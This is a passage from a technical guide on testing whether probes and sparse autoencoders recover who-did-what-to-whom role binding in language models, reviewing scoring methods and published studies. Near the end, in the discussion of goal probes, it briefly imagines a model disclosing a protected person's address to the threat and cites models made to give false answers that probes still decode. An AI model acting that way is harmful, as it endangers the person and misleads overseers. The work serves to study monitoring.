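A more serious problem is that filtering removes the cases that best show whether a method is reading the model at all. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, 2026) studied circuits, small parts of a network that are supposed to account for some behaviour, in this case GPT-2 small's ability to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. If the prompts it got wrong had been filtered out, the circuits would have seemed almost perfect.

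The same thing could happen in a role-swap test. When the model answers correctly, its answer matches the text, so a method can score just as well by working out the roles from traces of the words and their order as by reading the model's own binding. The two kinds of method can give different answers when the model makes a mistake. If the doctor did the treating and the model answers "lawyer", a method that also returns "lawyer" is probably reading something the model uses. A result of "doctor" is harder to interpret, because the model might have encoded the roles correctly and gone wrong only when answering.

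The best approach is probably to report results for all families together, then separately for families the model got entirely right and families where it made errors. For the families with errors, evaluators should compare the method's output with both the model's answers and the true roles.

### Five conditions for passing

| A method should | A reader that doesn't |
|---|---|
| change its answer when participants swap roles | a list of active concepts |
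| keep its answer under a paraphrase | a detector that reacts to every edit |
| name the right filler for each role | a feature that is active for one sentence of each pair but doesn't identify anyone |
| work on participants and verbs that it wasn't fitted to | a probe that has learned what "Ana" looks like near the start of a sentence |
| beat a matched control | a probe that does just as well on a random part of the activation |

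A method must also name the right filler for each role, because it can respond perfectly to swaps and paraphrases with its labels reversed, reporting Ana as the threat whenever she is the one to protect. Checking both roles matters when there is a bystander. For "Protect Ana from Ben while Cleo waits", a method that returns Ana as the protected person and Cleo as the threat should get no credit. Three people can fill two roles in six ways, so random guessing gets one sentence in six right, compared with one in two without a bystander.

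The unseen verbs should be new to the method but familiar to the model, such as "guard" and "shield" for a method fitted to "protect". A model may not learn the roles of an invented verb. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and small language models the verb "blorked" from active sentences in which white things always blorked red things, then tested them on passives. The forty people were about as accurate on the passives as on the actives, but every model was less accurate. Some of the models, including BERT and Llama 3.2 1B, succeeded when the sentences instead had people blorking drinks, so that the verb could mean something like "drink". If a method fails on "blork", the reason may be that the model never learned the verb's roles.

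A matched control is necessary because 50% is often the wrong baseline. Dawlah and colleagues trained a probe on a random subspace of the activations, and it got 59% to 64% of roles right, so a method of the same size that scored 60% would have shown very little. The right control depends on the method. For one that edits activations, it might be an equally large edit in a random direction.

### Scoring whole families

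The sentence is a poor unit for scoring because a simple rule can get many sentences right. Here is how five readers would do on the doctor and lawyer family, or on many families like it:

| Reader | Active sentences right | All sentences right | Families entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the first noun as the agent | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always names the doctor | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses separately for each sentence | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
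| Is right on actives and guesses on passives | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| Groups sentences correctly by role, then guesses once per family which group has the doctor as agent | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first-noun rule gets every active sentence right. On all four sentences it scores 50%, but so do three other readers that behave differently. If a family counts only when all four answers are right, the first-noun rule scores zero, because it always gets both passives wrong. A reader that guesses each answer independently has a 1 in 16 chance (½ × ½ × ½ × ½) of getting a family right. The reader in the last row gets half of the families entirely right and the other half entirely wrong, which suggests that it distinguishes the roles correctly and errs only in labelling them.

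The same accuracy by sentence can give very different family scores. If Qwen's 79.0% covers 2,400 sentences in 600 families of four, Qwen made 504 mistakes. The number of families entirely right could then range from 96 (16%), if no family has more than one mistake, to 474 (79%), if every affected family has four.

A family exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut gets at least one of its sentences wrong. The rule "the first noun is the agent unless the sentence contains 'by'" gets all four doctor and lawyer sentences right. Adding sentence forms such as clefts helps expose such rules, but it also makes a family harder to get entirely right. A method that is right on 95% of sentences, with independent errors, gets 81% of four-sentence families entirely right but only 54% of twelve-sentence families. Family scores are therefore comparable only between families of the same size, and it helps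 to report per-sentence accuracy alongside them.

The chance level also depends on the answer format. If a reader sees both sentences of a role-swap pair and picks the one in which the doctor is the agent, one guess labels both sentences. A reader who guesses at random then gets 1 family in 4 right.

### Confidence intervals

The family is also the right unit for estimating uncertainty. Sentences about the same doctor and lawyer share their nouns and verb, so a method that fails on one will often fail on the others, and four such failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

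With 2,400 independent sentences, a score of 79% would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.6 percentage points. If the results for the four sentences in each family were always all right or all wrong, the effective sample size would be 600 and the interval would be ±3.3 points. Between these extremes, the variance is 1 + 3ρ times its value for independent sentences, where ρ is the correlation between the results for two sentences in the same family.

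The correlation can also be negative. The first-noun rule gets exactly two of the four sentences right in every family, so its score is 50% whichever families the tester draws. Here ρ is −⅓ and the score's variance is zero. Treating the sentences as independent would therefore give too wide an interval.

A bootstrap handles both cases without an estimate of ρ. The tester draws 600 families at random from the 600 in the set, allowing repeats and keeping all the sentences in a family together, and computes the score. The tester repeats this several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Dawlah and colleagues resample families in this way 10,000 times, and Abtahi and Maksud do something similar, keeping together all the sentences about the same image.

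To test significance, Dawlah and colleagues give each family one score that should be around zero if the method finds nothing about roles. In that case, switching the labels "agent" and "patient" within a family would only reverse the sign of its score, and either sign would be equally likely. They therefore flip the signs at random 10,000 times and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real average.

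Resampling families estimates how much a result would vary across more families of the same kind, but it gives little evidence about new participants if the set has only a few. With three pairs of occupations, as in Dawlah and colleagues' main set, there are only ten different ways to draw three pairs with repeats, which is too few for a useful interval. Thirty pairs with 20 families each would give much better evidence about new participants than three pairs with 200 each, even though both sets have 600 families.

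### Telling a failure from an uninformative result

A method that doesn't pass hasn't necessarily failed, because the test may have too few families to tell. Suppose a method gets half of the families entirely right. With 24 families, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 31% to 69%, so it could still be right about two thirds of the time. With 600 families, the interval runs from 46% to 54%, which rules that out.

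The set-up also has to be able to detect success. One check is to run the same method on an easier distinction, such as which name came first, at the same token and layer. If the method can't find that either, the fault may be in the code or the choice of layer. For edits to activations, Dawlah and colleagues set a minimum effect on the model's answers in advance. If an edit falls short of it, they call the result uninterpretable rather than evidence against binding. The sentences also need to be checked. In Abtahi and Maksud's test, two of the larger models got every patient-first sentence right in all six languages, so the other models' failures can't be due to the sentences being impossible to understand.

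| Model distinguishes the roles | Method finds an easier distinction | Method passes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The method recovers the binding. |
| yes | yes | no | The method misses the binding, or the binding isn't where the method looks. |
| yes | no | no | The set-up may be broken. |
| no | yes | no | The model may have no binding to find. |
| no | yes | yes | The method may be working out the roles itself. |

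Researchers should fix the thresholds for each column before anyone sees the method's results. Abtahi and Maksud required 85% on images alone and 85% on sentences alone before interpreting a failure to combine the two. Without a rule like this, it is tempting to blame the model whenever a favoured method does badly.

In the last row of the table, a method passes on a model that fails the behavioural check. The model may encode the roles but not use them in its answers. But a flexible enough method may also have computed the roles itself from word order and "by", so the pass doesn't establish that the model encodes them.

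## Testing probes

Probes are especially likely to compute the roles themselves, because they are trained on labelled examples. A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts a property of the text, such as whether Ana is the agent. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts these weights until the probe's predictions match the labels as well as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged.

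### Choosing a token, a layer and a label

In a model that reads from left to right, what a probe can find depends on which token it reads. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" are identical up to the word "doctor", so the vector at "doctor" is the same in both, and a probe there can only guess the role. When the doctor comes second, the earlier words reveal the role. The best possible score at "doctor" across the four sentences is therefore 75%. A probe at the full stop doesn't have this limit, but the vector there may hold much else about the sentence, and the roles may be a small part of it.

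The token a probe reads also affects its label, which matters a great deal for new participants. At a name's own token, the label can be "this word is the agent", which is the same label for every name. At the full stop, the label has to identify a participant, as in "Ana is the agent".

Testing a probe on every layer and reporting the best score inflates the result. If 40 layers contained no information about roles and their errors were independent, the best of them would typically score 57% or 58% on 200 test sentences. Researchers should use the fitting set to choose the layer. Scoring three test sets separately also helps: new participants in familiar structures, familiar participants in new structures, and both new.

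A probe can do well even at a layer where the model has not yet computed the roles. For *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained probes to tell subjects from objects at each layer of BERT and GPT-2. The training nouns, 864 subjects and 864 objects, came from ordinary text, where words like "chef" tend to be subjects and words like "onion" tend to be objects. Average accuracy on ordinary sentences was high at every layer, including the earliest, where a word's vector reflects little except the word itself.

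Papadimitriou and colleagues then swapped the nouns to make sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". The probes classified both versions accurately only in the higher layers. To check whether rough position in the sentence could explain this, the researchers trained and tested probes on sentences in which words had moved by up to two places. Accuracy on nouns in unexpected roles fell almost to chance.

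That check doesn't exclude the rule that the noun before the verb is the subject, since moving words around breaks that rule too. The study therefore shows that word order overrides plausibility in later layers, but not that the models encode who did what to whom. Showing that would require testing passive sentences. In GPT-2, for example, the vector at "onion" can't depend on "chopped", which comes later, so a probe that correctly labels the onion as the subject must be relying on the fact that a noun so early in a clause is usually the subject.

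### Control tasks

A probe with enough weights can learn labels that are unrelated to what the model has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label each word with its part of speech, using vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model. Then they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one everywhere the word appeared, and trained the probes on those labels. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising which label each word has. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

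| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scores 97.3% on the real labels, and the linear probe scores 97.2%. But the 1,000-unit probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

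This measure has drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a table of the training words and their labels solves the control task without learning any weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. The control score therefore depends on how clearly the vectors identify each word as well as on the probe's capacity. Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes them as a baseline for probes.

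For a role probe, testing on new participants is a more direct check, because memorised labels are no help there.

Another baseline applies the same probe to an untrained model. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small transformers, the largest with 57 million parameters outside its embeddings, and probed them with questions such as "Who took a walk?" They scored the overlap between the probe's answer and the correct one out of 100. Probes scored 36 to 45 on the trained models and 24 to 26 on untrained ones, so training on word prediction added 12 to 19 points. Some of that gain could come from plausibility, because the sentences weren't role-swapped.

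### Similarity and classifiers in four older models

Denning and colleagues used role-swapped sentences to study BERT and GPT-2 Small, which have a little over 100 million parameters each, and Llama 2 and Persimmon, which have 7 and 8 billion. All four models date from 2023 or earlier and had learned only to predict words, so the results may not hold for current models. The researchers measured how similar sentences were by the angle between their vectors, taken at the full stop or, for BERT, at a marker that precedes the text.

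In the first experiment, with 94 base sentences, they also asked 117 people to rate how similar the sentences were. This is how the variants of "The lawyer saved the author" ranked, from most to least similar to it:

| Variant | Roles | All four models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | swapped | 1st | joint 3rd |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | 2nd | joint 1st |
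| The attorney rescued the writer | same | 3rd | joint 1st |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | swapped | 4th | joint 3rd |

People's ratings followed the roles. The models' ranking can be explained by words and syntax alone, since variants with the original words come first, and within each half of the ranking the active sentence ranks above the passive. The vectors may still encode the roles, because the angle between two vectors reflects every difference between them, and words and syntax may account for much more of the difference than roles do.

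The classifiers in the second experiment could detect a role signal that overall similarity hides. Denning and colleagues took pairs of sentences about giving with the same participants, subtracted one sentence's vector from the other's, and used a linear classifier to predict from the difference whether the roles were the same or opposite. They trained each classifier on 9,000 such pairs and tested it on 200 pairs with two structures that were not in its training data.

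Accuracy was mostly below 0.6, and guessing would give 0.5. The best layer, the fifth in GPT-2, averaged about 0.63, but its accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which two structures were new. In about a third of cases it was no better than chance. About 70% of people, with no training on the task, rated sentences with the same roles as more similar than sentences with opposite roles.

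The same test gave better results on attention heads, the components that set how much each word's vector draws on the vectors of other words. Denning and colleagues tested the 144 heads in BERT, the only one of the four models in which words can attend to both earlier and later words. The best head reached 0.79, with little variation between structures, but this is still below the 83% achievable by just looking for "by". The attention weights themselves are better evidence, because in most structures the verb attended more to the giver than to the recipient, and the recipient attended more to the giver than the giver did to the recipient.

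### Can subtraction reveal opposite roles?

The low scores for hidden units may be partly the classifier's fault. Suppose that a sentence's vector is the sum of a part for its structure and a part for its roles, and that the role part is +1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman gives. Subtracting one role part from the other then gives four possible results:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Roles | Difference |
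|---|---|---|---|
| man gives (+1) | man gives (+1) | same | 0 |
| woman gives (−1) | woman gives (−1) | same | 0 |
| man gives (+1) | woman gives (−1) | opposite | +2 |
| woman gives (−1) | man gives (+1) | opposite | −2 |

A linear classifier has a single threshold, and no threshold puts +2 and −2 on one side and 0 on the other, so it can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. The structures don't help, because any given pair of them shifts all four differences by the same amount. Denning and colleagues also tried joining the two vectors end to end, but the same limit applies. The four cases then form the corners of a square, with "same" on one diagonal and "opposite" on the other, and no straight line separates the diagonals.

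The limit disappears if the order of subtraction depends on the roles. If the sentence in which the man gives always came first, opposite roles would always produce +2. Some scores, including the 0.995 in GPT-2 and the 0.79 for BERT's best head, are above 0.75, so either the order carried information or the activations don't fit this simple picture. But a score of 0.6 is less bad if 0.75 was the highest a classifier could reach. A fairer test would train a probe on single sentences, labeled by whether the man is the giver, and then try it on new structures.

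### Why a probe can fail on new participants

Even this fairer test would not show that a probe works for people it hasn't seen, and the tensor product code suggests why it might not. When the names are at right angles to one another, and so are the roles, the code is a table with a 1 in each occupied cell, and a linear probe has one weight per cell. After training on sentences about Ana and Ben, with the label "Ana is the agent", it could have these weights:

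| | Agent | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | +1 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 |

The probe scores "Ana paid Ben" +2 and "Ben paid Ana" −2, so it separates this pair perfectly. It scores both "Cleo paid Dan" and "Dan paid Cleo" 0. The model encodes the roles just as clearly for Cleo and Dan, but the probe has no weights for reading them.

More generally, the probe's score for "Cleo paid Dan" is the dot product

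(Ana − Ben) · (Cleo − Dan)

and the score for "Dan paid Cleo" is the same number with the opposite sign. Names in a real model are unlikely to be at exact right angles. If Ana and Cleo share a component for being women, and Ben and Dan one for being men, the dot product is positive and the probe has in effect learned "the woman is the agent". It then gets every sentence about Cleo and Dan right if the label records Cleo's role, and every one wrong if it records Dan's.

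Giving the probe the vector of the person being asked about doesn't solve this. For "Ana paid Ben", the answer to "is this person the agent?" should be yes for Ana and no for Ben, and for "Ben paid Ana" it should be the reverse. A linear probe adds a score for the sentence to a score for the person. The two yes cases contain each sentence and each person once, and so do the two no cases. Both pairs therefore have the same total score, so the probe can't put both yes cases above the threshold and both no cases below it. The probe has to multiply the person's vector by the sentence's code. If the person is fixed, this multiplication reduces to a fixed set of weights on the sentence's code, so a linear probe can read "Ana is the agent".

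This could explain why Dawlah and colleagues' linear probes, applied at the end of the sentence, got 97.5% to 98.9% of roles right for familiar pairs of occupations but only about 28% for a new pair. A probe might get nearly all the sentences about a new pair right or nearly all of them wrong, depending on how that pair happens to resemble the old ones. With only three pairs, success on one and failure on two would average about 33%. The researchers, however, attribute the below-chance result to the probing set-up.

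Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, offer an explanation for such failures that doesn't involve binding. Models may pack more concepts into a vector than it has dimensions. A boundary that is straight in concept space can then be curved in activation space, so a linear probe can classify familiar combinations of concepts perfectly but fail on new ones. They estimate that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. The activation vectors of many language models have a few thousand dimensions.

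A control task could show whether a role probe has learned a separate rule for each pair of people. For each pair, the tester picks one person at random, and the label records that person's role. The label might record Ana's role for Ana and Ben, but Dan's for Cleo and Dan. If the probe learns these labels as easily as labels that follow a consistent rule, such as always recording the woman's role, its accuracy on pairs it was trained on is not evidence that it has learned a general rule.

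A probe can handle new people by using a linear map trained to predict the agent's vector from the sentence's vector, then checking which participant's vector is closest to the result. This comparison supplies the multiplication that the linear map lacks. Zhang and McCoy built linear probes from a fitted tensor product code in a similar way. Their probes identified a sentence's subject about as well as ordinary trained probes, but the candidates always came from a known list of occupations.

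### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, also use multiplication, but they first find the fillers and then test which ones belong together. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", they try to recover from the activations that Greg is the nurse and Laura the physicist. They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

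The first stage uses linear probes for names, countries, occupations and foods. The vector for "nurse" is the average activation for nurses minus the average over all occupations. At each token, the occupation probe returns the occupation whose vector has the largest dot product with the activation, or nothing if every dot product is below a threshold. The output of this stage is an unordered set of concepts, such as Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist.

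The second stage relies on earlier work, which found by intervention that the activation at "Greg" contains a binding vector as well as a vector for the name, and that "nurse" has a corresponding one. Feng and colleagues look for a matrix that gives a large number when multiplied by the binding vectors of a name and an attribute that belong together, and a small number otherwise. They find it as follows:

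1. They estimate the average difference between the binding vectors of the first and second person, and use it to move both people's binding vectors to the midpoint. They do the same for the attributes. The model should then have no way to tell who has which attribute, and choose between the two at random.
2. They consider a small push to the name's activation in one direction and to the attribute's activation in another, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
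3. They calculate this effect for all combinations of directions at once, as a matrix of second derivatives. A large entry means that two pushes restore the binding together.
4. They keep the 50 most important dimensions of the matrix, out of 5,120.

The method scores how strongly two tokens belong together by projecting both activations onto these 50 dimensions and taking a weighted dot product. It then assigns each attribute to the name with the highest score.

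Each test passage gave a country, an occupation and a food for each of two people, six facts in all. The researchers fitted the probes to simple templates, then tested them on those templates, on short stories GPT-3.5 wrote from the same kind of facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. They measured how often the probes got all six facts right, and how much the probes' output overlapped with the true facts, calculated as the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either.

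| Text | Probe: all six right | Probe: overlap | Asking the model: all six right | Asking the model: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |

The right baseline for the overlap is about one third. A method that found every concept but gave all six attributes to the same person would get three facts right and three wrong, so its output and the truth would share three of nine distinct facts. When Feng and colleagues replaced their 50 dimensions with 50 random ones, the overlap on templates was 0.33. The gap between 0.33 and 0.99 is good evidence that the probe recovers binding and not only concepts.

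But binding a person to an occupation is easier than binding people to roles. An occupation probe already reveals the relation, since "nurse" can only be someone's job. In "Ana paid Ben", both fillers are names, and the score for whether they belong together is symmetric, so it would be the same whichever of them paid. The method would need a way to bind each name to a role, which Feng and colleagues list as future work. Their score also depends partly on token order, and it didn't clearly separate the second person from the third in a passage about three people.

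In later work, Dawlah and colleagues tested agents and patients directly. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) estimates binding vectors from half of its names and tests them on the other half, which guards against memorised names.

### Decoding a role and using it

A probe that passes every check described so far shows that the activations contain the role, but not that the model uses it. Denning and colleagues leave open whether the attention head that tracked givers and recipients affects BERT's predictions. Griffiths and Musolesi tested for effects by removing neurons that were selectively active for agents. In small models the task depended on these neurons, but in large ones they interfered with it. Neurons selective for times mattered at every size.

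A probe can also recover roles when the model's answers no longer reflect them. When Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before their templates, the model's answers were entirely right for only 7% of passages, compared with 98% for the probe. After they trained the model to answer wrongly in Spanish, its answers had an overlap of 0.00 with the truth, while the probe's had 0.68.

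This property is useful in a probe that checks whether a model is reporting a text honestly, but it could be a serious weakness in a probe for goals. If a model were given the instruction "Protect Ana from Ben", such a probe might still identify Ana as the person to protect while the model was giving Ben her address.

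## Testing lists of dictionary features

A probe tests for one property that a researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to be more open-ended. It turns an activation into a list of features, each with a strength, which a person reads to see what the model is representing. If the lists for "Protect Ana from Ben" and "Protect Ben from Ana" both contain just protecting, Ana and Ben, the SAE has produced a bag of concepts that doesn't show who is being protected from whom.

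### From an activation to a list

An SAE is a small network trained on many activations from one place in a model. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write its calculation in two steps, where x is the activation:

strengths = τ(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

reconstruction = W_d × strengths + b_d

Each row of Wₑ is the detector for one feature. Its dot product with the activation, adjusted by the constants b_d and bₑ, measures how strongly the feature is present. The function τ then sets low values to zero, so only a few features stay active. Each column of W_d is a feature's direction, and the second step adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their strengths. Training brings the reconstruction closer to x while keeping the number of active features small. A common variant, the top-k SAE, keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

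General-purpose SAEs, trained on ordinary text, have large dictionaries. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) used two published sets, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The Gemma Scope SAEs have about 16,000 features for activations of 2,304 numbers, with roughly 100 features active at a time. The Llama Scope SAEs have about 32,000 features for activations of 4,096 numbers. The features come without names. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, or have a language model write the label, as *VASAE* (2026) describes.

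The reconstruction is a sum of concept vectors, so it can lose the roles. The reconstructions of two role-swapped sentences differ only if the SAE has features for combinations such as Ana-as-threat, or if the same features activate at different strengths.

### Running a role-swap pair through an SAE

The tester runs every sentence in a family through the model and uses the SAE to encode the activation at the same position in each, such as the full stop. The tester then compares which features are active, their strengths and their labels.

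*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives measures for comparing the features active on two prompts. If A and B are the two sets of active features, their overlap is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, and the newly active fraction is the share of B that is not in A. Two lists of 100 features with 90 in common have an overlap of 90/110, or 82%, and a newly active fraction of 10%.

These numbers need a baseline, because harmless edits change the list too. Bolik and colleagues put adjectives in front of nouns, turning "shovel" into "yellow shovel", and recorded which features were active at the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's features switched off, and the share grew as they added more adjectives. If features were simply a list of properties, a yellow shovel would keep all of the shovel's features and gain some for yellow. They found similar trends in models with 270 million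 to 27 billion parameters. A role swap that changes 30% of the active features is therefore uninformative unless paraphrases change clearly fewer. Top-k SAEs complicate this further, because a new feature can enter a full list only by displacing an old one.

The result can also depend on which SAE is used. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that features found in only one of several training runs are often quite interpretable, so any single run probably misses some interpretable features. If one SAE has no feature for a role, another SAE for the same layer might still have one.

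### Three ways to fail

The numbers in the following examples are invented. In the first, no feature depends on role, so both sentences produce the same list: protecting 6.0, Ana 4.0, Ben 4.0. The model may still encode the roles in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. An SAE that explains 97% of the variation in a model's activations can miss a role difference that accounts for 1% of it. To check, a tester can train one probe on the SAE's reconstructions and another on the reconstruction errors (the activations minus the reconstructions). If only the second probe recovers the roles, the SAE has dropped them.

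In the second example, the features depend on role but their labels omit it:

| Feature | Label | "Protect Ana from Ben" | "Protect Ben from Ana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 812 | the name Ana | 5.0 | 0 |
| 3007 | the name Ana | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1290 | the name Ben | 0 | 5.0 |
| 4410 | the name Ben | 4.5 | 0 |

The two sentences have no active features in common, but the feature labels for both are "the name Ana, the name Ben". Feature 812 is easy to mislabel because the texts that activate it most strongly all contain "Ana", and the labeller doesn't see the texts that contain "Ana" but don't activate it. Showing the labeller role-swapped sentences as well would help.

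In the third, the roles are spread over the strengths of weak features. Suppose the three strongest features are protecting, Ana and Ben in every sentence, and two weaker ones vary:

| Sentence | Protected | Feature g | Feature h | g − h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You must protect Ana from Ben. | Ana | 1.2 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| From Ben you must protect Ana. | Ana | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.4 |
| You must protect Ben from Ana. | Ben | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
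| From Ana you must protect Ben. | Ben | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

The top three features are the same for all four sentences. A longer list would include g and h, but both are active in every sentence, and no threshold on either one separates the roles. Only the difference between their strengths does. A classifier fitted to the strengths would find that difference, but it would be a probe on features instead of raw activations, and would need the same checks as any other probe. Its success would show that the SAE preserves the roles, but not that a person could read them from the list.

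As of early December 2026, no role-swap test of a general-purpose SAE appears to have been published. Dawlah and colleagues tried to read roles from several parts of the activation but did not include SAE features. The closest evidence comes from SAEs trained on narrow sets of sentences.

### Occupations as subjects and objects

Zhang and McCoy filled the template "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]" with every combination of 77 occupations and five verbs (see, help, visit, teach and call). This produced 77 × 77 × 5 = 29,645 sentences, including the role-swapped partner of each one. They studied three embedding models, which are trained to turn a text into a single vector, and three language models, for which they used the final layer's vector at the full stop.

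Zhang and McCoy first fitted tensor product codes, which multiply each word's vector by a vector for its role. On new sentences, the share of the variation in the activations that the codes explained (R²) was 0.90 to 0.94 for the embedding models and 0.64 to 0.74 for the language models. They suggest that the language models' fit is lower because their full-stop vectors weren't trained to represent sentences. A high R² isn't in itself evidence of binding. A code with a single role for both subject and object would explain about half of the variation due to the occupations, even if each occupation had unrelated vectors as subject and as object.

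They then compared three kinds of SAE. The first was an ordinary top-k SAE. The second was a supervised SAE with 159 features: one for each occupation as subject, one for each occupation as object and one for each verb. An extra training objective tied each of these features to its concept. They calculated the third SAE's features from the tensor product code, with no SAE training.

They scored each feature by its quality, the probability that the feature is more active on a random sentence containing its concept than on one without it. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 50%. A top-k SAE's features don't come with concepts, so each was assigned whichever of the 159 concepts it fitted best on the training sentences.

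| Model | Fit of tensor product code (R²) | Quality: ordinary SAE | Quality: supervised | Quality: constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.94 | 72.5% | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.92 | 92.6% | 97.3% | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

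A feature could score very well without depending on role, so these scores may not show that even ordinary SAEs learn features such as "actor as subject". For example, a feature might be equally active whenever the word "actor" appears. Of the 29,260 sentences in which the actor is not the subject, only 380, or 1.3%, have the actor as object. The feature would tie on those and be right about all the others, so its quality as an "actor as subject" feature would be 99.35%.

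All the ordinary SAEs scored below that, so features that only detect words could explain their scores. They can't explain the 99.99% scored by ModernBERT's supervised SAE, whose features can be wrong on at most about 1% of the comparisons between a noun as subject and the same noun as object. A better role-swap measure would compare sentences that have "actor" as subject only with sentences that have "actor" as object. A feature for the bare word would then score 50%. Zhang and McCoy's sentences would allow this comparison, but their single template always puts the subject first, so a feature that seems to detect "actor" as subject could still be detecting "actor" as first noun.

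### Why a narrow SAE may learn features that a general one lacks

Even if some of these SAEs learned real role features, a general-purpose SAE might have none, because its training data are so different. In Zhang and McCoy's sentences, only the subject, verb and object change, so there is little else for the features to represent. "The actor" is the subject of one sentence in 77, or about 300 of the training sentences, and the ordinary SAEs were trained on those sentences 200 times. They had between 1,024 and 4,096 features for 159 concepts, whereas a Gemma Scope SAE has about 16,000 features for everything in ordinary text.

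Even with the narrow SAEs, Zhang and McCoy found it essential to restart inactive features often during training to get features like "doctor as subject". For the language models, they chose the SAEs with the highest feature quality from dozens of training runs, which requires already having a list of the right concepts. The chosen SAEs kept 64 or 128 features active for sentences in which only three words vary, so their raw lists are much longer than subject, verb and object.

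In ordinary text, most combinations of a word and a role are rare, and SAEs seem to learn rare features poorly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial activations made from known features, some much more common than others. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. In a simpler version of the experiment, one SAE reconstructed the activations well but recovered only 3 of 3,200 features. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found a feature for Ana as a threat.

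### Names that the model is about to say

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) compares the same name in two roles, then tests whether the resulting features affect the model. The study has five stages: stating hypotheses in advance, extracting features, testing their causal effects, testing their robustness, and evaluating them as monitors. It uses GPT-2 small and prompts of the form "When Mary and Tom went to the [place], Tom gave a [object] to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and Tom is the subject. Either name can come first, so word order doesn't identify the roles.

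Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on 2,000 such prompts, using the last token's activation at layer 9. Each of the 16 names had at least one feature that was strongly active (30 to 52 on average) when the name was the indirect object and weakly active (0 to 7) when it was the subject. These features depend on role, at least in this template. But the indirect object is also the word the model is about to produce, so a feature that seems to represent "Mary is the recipient" may only represent "the next word is Mary". Prompts where the next word should be the giver's name would distinguish these two interpretations.

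The causal stage partly supported the features. Removing a feature from the activation reduced the model's preference for a name by an average of 0.67 logits, roughly halving the odds, when that name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. But the model still preferred the right name on 98.4% of prompts after Munigety removed the fifteen most selective features at once.

Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary, because the model has other pathways. The claim that they contribute is well supported, but removing all fifteen features is a weaker test of necessity than it sounds. The ten most selective features are each selective for a different name, so on any one prompt most of the removed features concern people who aren't mentioned. Removing every feature related to Mary on prompts about Mary would be a better test.

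The most selective features were not the most influential. Sid's feature was 321 times as active when Sid was the indirect object as when Sid was the subject, and removing it caused a drop of 0.34 logits. Jane's feature had a ratio of only 19, but removing it caused a drop of 1.16 logits. Across ten features, the correlation between this ratio and the causal effect was −0.56. This is suggestive, but ten unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation at least that far from zero about 9% of the time.

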